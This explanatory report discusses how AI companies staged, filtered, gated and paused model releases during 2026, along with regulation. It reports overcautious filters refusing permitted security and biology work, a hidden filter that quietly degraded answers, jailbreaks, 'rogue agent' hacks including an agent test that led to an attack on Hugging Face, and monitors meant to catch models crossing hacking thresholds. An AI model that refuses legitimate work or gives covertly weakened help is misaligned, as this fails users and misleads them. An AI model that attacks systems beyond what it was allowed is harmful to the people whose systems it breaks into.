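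Anthropic's actual head start was 63 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5. It arguably lasted longer, because Fable 5's filters still kept most of the hacking ability from attackers. But it could also be counted as only 16 days, because attackers could by then try to misuse a competitor's model, GPT-5.5. Landolt and colleagues leave both filters and competition between companies to future work.

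The success probabilities are the weakest part of the paper. Nobody has measured them, so GPT-5.1 estimated them from test results while playing five experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Because the same model played every role, the estimates could easily share the same mistakes, and the random draws cover only the range over which the estimates differed. The 95 percent figure is therefore not the probability that a head start was right for Mythos.

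The cost of delay is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one at which the best head start was neither zero nor the whole game. A company losing a lot of money each week would choose a shorter head start or none. Landolt and colleagues also assume that the company cares about defenders' losses as much as its own. They acknowledge that a real company might release too early.

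Some of the simplifications favour defenders. The game's defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and no attacker obtains the model early. In reality, outsiders were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The result persuasively explains why defenders need a better model than attackers have, but it is poor evidence for a head start of any particular number of weeks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which included open-weight releases among the alternatives, found that a head start was best in under a third of its cases.

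### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI took a narrower approach at about the same time. It trained a version of GPT-5.4, called GPT-5.4-Cyber, to refuse fewer security requests, and offered it only to vetted experts through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that GPT-5.4-Cyber could look for malware and flaws in finished programs without their source code. This approach keeps more of a model's value than Glasswing did in April, because customers can use an ordinary version while defenders use the permissive one. Anthropic did much the same in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

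OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The model went on general sale in July.

### What filters cost

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of every million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99 percent of these but also blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. It would stop 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If each harmless request blocked costs a user $1, the filter is worth having only when the average harmful request it stops would have done more than $101 of damage. Help with a cyberattack could easily do that much damage, but a rude poem probably wouldn't.

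Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker with a minor jailbreak would get nothing dangerous. After the jailbreak that led to the forced withdrawal in June, Anthropic added a filter that interrupted routine programming more often.

The filters affected 5 percent of sessions on average, but they affected security researchers more than most users. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, said Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely connected to security, including a request to read a blog post. SC Media reported that another researcher, Matt Suiche, set off the filters by asking the model to "write secure code". AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, which was used to test an earlier set of filters, refused to help analyse malware that was attacking users of Anthropic's own programming tool.

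Biologists lost even more, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic still does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

Filters also make a model harder to evaluate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8 percent of the tasks meant for Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. When a filter blocked a request, programmers who had connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had arranged for a weaker model to take over.

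The angriest reaction was to a filter that users could not see. Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would quietly give weaker help with some requests related to building advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic's reasoning, quoted by Willison (2026), was that people can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden filter can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. But users who do not know about a filter cannot appeal against it, and may blame themselves or trust a bad answer.

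Anthropic apologised within days and made the filter visible (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Jeremy Howard, who had written about GPT-2, proposed the opposite restriction. He wanted the company with the best model to stop using it for its own frontier research and let everyone else have it. This would reduce the danger of a company using a withheld model to build stronger ones, but rivals could use it to overtake the company that released it.

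No public figure shows how many customers left because of these filters. Those with the most reason to leave were security and biology specialists, who may be a small share of sales but can do some of the most valuable work with such a model. A company can win some of them back by vetting them and removing the filters that get in their way. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October:

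| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but now longer because of demand |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

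Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized access together with the US government. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation must show that it has existed for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. People who work alone cannot get help writing exploits at any access level, however good their reasons. Attackers can avoid the application process by using stolen accounts or open-weight models.

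## Setting the gate, deciding, and lifting it

After a company has estimated the harm and other downsides of releasing a model, someone still has to decide whether to release it, usually with customers waiting and rivals close behind. A deployment gate makes it harder for that pressure to determine the decision, because the company states its conditions for release in advance and names the people who judge whether the model has met them.

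### How a gate works

The company first writes a threshold, before anyone knows how the model will perform. A useful threshold names a dangerous ability, a test for it, and what the company will do if the model has it. For example, the company could promise not to release any model that breaks into a defended test network unless the model's filters have survived 1,000 hours of attack by outside experts. Employees can hold the company to that promise, but not to a vague one to take extra care with models that are good at hacking.

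Companies cannot fully test every version of a model, so they also need a warning level below the threshold. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might become dangerous before its next full assessment. The faster models improve, the lower the warning level should be. Suppose a company's threshold is a hacking task that takes an expert 100 hours, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated. The warning level should then be about 64 hours if full assessments are three months apart, or about 41 hours if they are six months apart. Anthropic lengthened its own interval from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter one had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

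Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, and someone else has to be able to object. An objection is most effective when the default is to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a default for training and testing. If automated monitors find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's on-call staff had let the test that led to the Hugging Face attack continue. A release gate can use the same default, so that the model is withheld if there is a disagreement or a missing signature.

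Finally, the company publishes its decision and says what would make it reconsider. Those triggers should include a new jailbreak, a serious incident, and better tools that let the same model do more. Google DeepMind repeats its assessment if a later version has much greater abilities. After an incident, it may also revise its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

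### What three companies' policies require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all let themselves release a model that has crossed their highest thresholds, provided they judge its protections good enough.

| Company | Thresholds | What the company must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with new ones; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Maintain stated protections and explain in a risk report whether the benefits justify the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
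| OpenAI | High and Critical | High: have sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: have them during development too | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked and critical capability levels | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before outside release, with a safety case at critical levels | An "appropriate governance function" |

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a stricter gate than its present one, allowing the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The present policy relies on written arguments instead. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision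 and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Neither the board nor the trust has to approve the report unless it relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models.

Anthropic's employees have some means of objecting. At least 200 of them receive the full risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not assess whether its decisions were good.

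Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so its decision to restrict Mythos Preview fell outside the policy. The other two companies' policies have one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented ones. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's safety leaders, can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections, but it cannot overrule the company's leadership. A safety committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release, a power that state attorneys general insisted on when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

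Google DeepMind does not say who sits on its governance function. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique, calls the governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The company's own framework requires it to show that its safeguards are adequate before it gives outsiders a model that people could misuse, but not before it uses that model internally. If a model could automate AI research, the company must also show this before high-risk internal use.

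All three policies set a standard that someone has to interpret. OpenAI must "sufficiently" minimise the risk, Google DeepMind must make it "acceptable", and Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify it. Unlike the aviation and nuclear rules, none of them gives a probability of catastrophe above which release is forbidden. An outsider can therefore check whether a company followed its procedure much more easily than whether it made the right decision.

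### How OpenAI released a model it rated Critical

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

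On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first it had given any model. It had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could break into many well-defended systems by finding and exploiting new flaws, with no human directing the attack. OpenAI still later released GPT-6 Astra, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same rating.

This was consistent with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which does not forbid the release of a model rated Critical. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The rating depends on what the model can do, whereas the release decision depends on what users can get it to do once the safeguards are on. AISI ran its December tests without those safeguards, so the results support the rating but are little help in deciding whether to release the model.

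The weak point is the timing of OpenAI's requirements. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards that level needed. OpenAI was still working out many of those safeguards in August, when it already had the model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time. The new safeguards may be good, and the expense suggests they are not just for show. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. But a company that writes its standard when it already has a valuable model will find it hard to choose one that the model cannot meet.

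### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after the incidents it disclosed in late July. On 30 November, Amodei announced further measures, which news reports sometimes confused with each other. The six-week delay applies to training the next model, while the pause on releases is separate and has no set length.

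CNN reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei explained that the company's misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

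The training delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January, Ortutay reported for the Associated Press. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress fell short. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the third measure, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment.

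| Measure | What ends it | How clear the condition is |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Misuse filters reach the standard Anthropic thinks they need | It names a goal, but no score, date or outside judge |
| Limited internal use of one model | More testing and stronger monitoring | It does not say how much is enough |
| Pretraining delayed | At least six weeks pass, and Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | The earliest date is clear, but "satisfied" is not |
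| Wait before use in capabilities research | 14 days pass | The end is clear, but Anthropic decides which models count |

The 14-day wait is the easiest to check and may be the least demanding. It ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything, so its value depends on what Anthropic does with the two weeks. According to Nolan, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to build the next one.

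The release pause matters most to customers, and the conditions for ending it are the vaguest. Anthropic could name who will judge the filters and when, even without publishing an exact pass mark. It has some reason not to publish one, since attackers keep changing their methods and a filter that passes a fixed test in December may fail in March. Its safety policy contains a goal that would serve as a condition for lifting the pause. Anthropic wants its internal testers to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The company could promise to keep the pause until its testers have met that goal and then failed to break the new filters.

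Without something like this, when Anthropic lifts the pause, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it did so because the filters improved or because a competitor launched a better model. They faced the same uncertainty about Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June.

### How gates fail

Companies can move a threshold once they see a model is close to it. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model was about to need by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was more critical of the company's conduct around that release.

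In 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. The threshold covers AI that doubles the rate of progress relative to the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the work. In July, Anthropic decided not to count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding research up dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Four months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI. It is unclear whether this meets the threshold, which concerns overall ability and uses a different starting point. If a risk report covers a model above the threshold and is heavily redacted, Anthropic must get an outside review of it.

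Anthropic logs these changes publicly and admits that the threshold has been hard to define. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of the threshold took more subjective judgment than it would like. It decided to publish sabotage risk reports for such models without waiting for a clear answer. This is sensible when the test is unreliable, because the extra precaution no longer depends on the result.

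The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that companies should be able to change their rules, because AI changes quickly and rigid promises can bind a company to measures that no longer help. It says that policies should make it difficult to change a good rule for a bad reason, without making every change difficult. A company could meet both concerns by tightening thresholds at any time but applying relaxed ones only to models it has not yet tested.

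Launch dates put pressure on testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Hurried tests like these make a model look safer than it is, because testers miss abilities that users later find. A company can guard against this by setting the amount of testing in advance and announcing a launch date only after the model has passed.

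The people who decide whether to release a model often gain from releasing it. At Anthropic the chief executive and an officer employed by the company make the final decision, and at OpenAI the leadership does. Employees who knew about the unreleased models told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought their executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us". That would be easier to believe if someone with no stake in the launch also had to approve the decision. Anthropic's trust could do this, but at present it usually hears about the decision afterwards.

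A pause can also fail if the developer doesn't say what would end it. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until smaller experiments gave it more evidence that its models were aligned. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. Without a stated threshold, the company might restart too early because nobody can point to a condition it has missed, or leave a safe model unused because nobody wants to approve it. Every pause should therefore have a review date and a plan for a model that never passes, such as restricting access or deleting the weights.

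### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators used to test models for short periods and on the company's terms. Since October 2026, some have worked inside the companies. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. At that point, its other evaluators had less access and more limited rights to publish. By the end of November, Johnson also listed the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as embedded evaluators.

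OpenAI reached agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot, because a warning published a month after a launch cannot influence it, and for open weights the warning would come too late to help at all.

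Anthropic's policy has separate rules for outside reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. Together they see the whole report, except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days and to say in them whether the public version leaves out anything important to their disagreements with the company. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

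Embedded evaluators can see things that a visiting tester would miss, such as whether staff are ignoring alarms or rushing a test. The company still decides whether to release a model, so the evaluators' power comes from what they can tell the public. They would have more influence if the company had to publish their opinion on the day it released the model.

### Who else can block a release

Companies can release general-purpose AI models in the European Union without prior approval, but the EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of the most powerful models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

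Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories agree to release a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, and to give the EU's AI Office a report on the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the same sequence, from identifying systemic risks to deciding whether to accept them. The code makes the companies' internal gates a commitment to a regulator, but it doesn't make them stricter, because the companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

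The United States has no law requiring approval before an AI model is released, but its government has stopped releases anyway. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said that it did not create a licensing requirement. The same month, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework.

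This system can stop a dangerous model, but it lacks most of what makes a gate useful. Companies cannot prepare for a threshold they have not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. There are also no published conditions under which officials must lift the block.

State laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, report on new frontier models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation but cannot use the law to stop a release. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version without the ban.

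Amodei wants Congress to go further. In an outline for legislation published with the November measures, he proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a way to slow the whole frontier. The government could slow the frontier by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, or by blocking the training or release of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. He prefers blocking because it rewards companies for making their models safer. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted.

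He also thinks states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points and adds that liability alone cannot ensure safety, because a company's incentives differ from society's. The invented company had this problem, since its break-even probability was 16 percent and society's was 2.5 percent.

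A federal power to block releases would bind every American developer, so a careful company that waited would no longer lose customers to a less careful American rival. That also makes the power attractive to Anthropic, which has already accepted delays that its rivals have not. The main practical difficulty is expertise, because an agency that cannot test models itself would have to rely on the companies' own results. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise recommends that governments strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. Congress could avoid repeating the problems of June by requiring the agency to publish its thresholds, give reasons for each decision and hear appeals quickly.

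### A release memorandum

A company can record the whole decision on one page. The example below returns to the invented company that considered a six-month delay and adds more invented details.

| Item | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The ability, the test, the consequence and the date of writing | Written before training ended: no general release of a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus, unless its filters pass outside testing |
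| Test results | What the model did, and what testers did not try | Without safeguards, it helped with four of six steps, and results on two were unclear. The filters passed |
| Harm of a full release | Best estimate and range | $114 million, but anywhere from $24 million to $1 billion |
| Cost of withholding | Losses to the company and to others | $92 million and $54 million |
| Options | Gain compared with withholding | Full release $32 million, stricter filters $74 million, vetted users only $23.5 million |
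| Decision | What the company will release, and to whom | General release with stricter filters |
| Risks that remain either way | Internal use and theft, with a person responsible | Staff use an unfiltered version. The head of security reports monthly |
| Objections | The objector's own words, and a reply | "The two unclear steps need more work." Tests continue, and the filters cover both steps |
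| Signatures | The decider, and someone with no stake in the launch | The chief executive and an independent evaluator |
| Publication | What the company will publish, when, and what it will leave out | This page on release day, without details that would help attackers |
| What would reopen the decision | Events or results that anyone can recognise | A jailbreak that defeats the filters, or a new harm estimate above $227 million (vetted users only) or $584 million (withdraw the model) |
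| Review date and default | When the decision expires, and what happens then | After 90 days, access shrinks to vetted users unless both signatories renew it |
| If withheld: lifting condition | The test, the judge, the deadline, and the plan if the model never passes | Outside testers fail to break new filters within six months, or the company retires the model |
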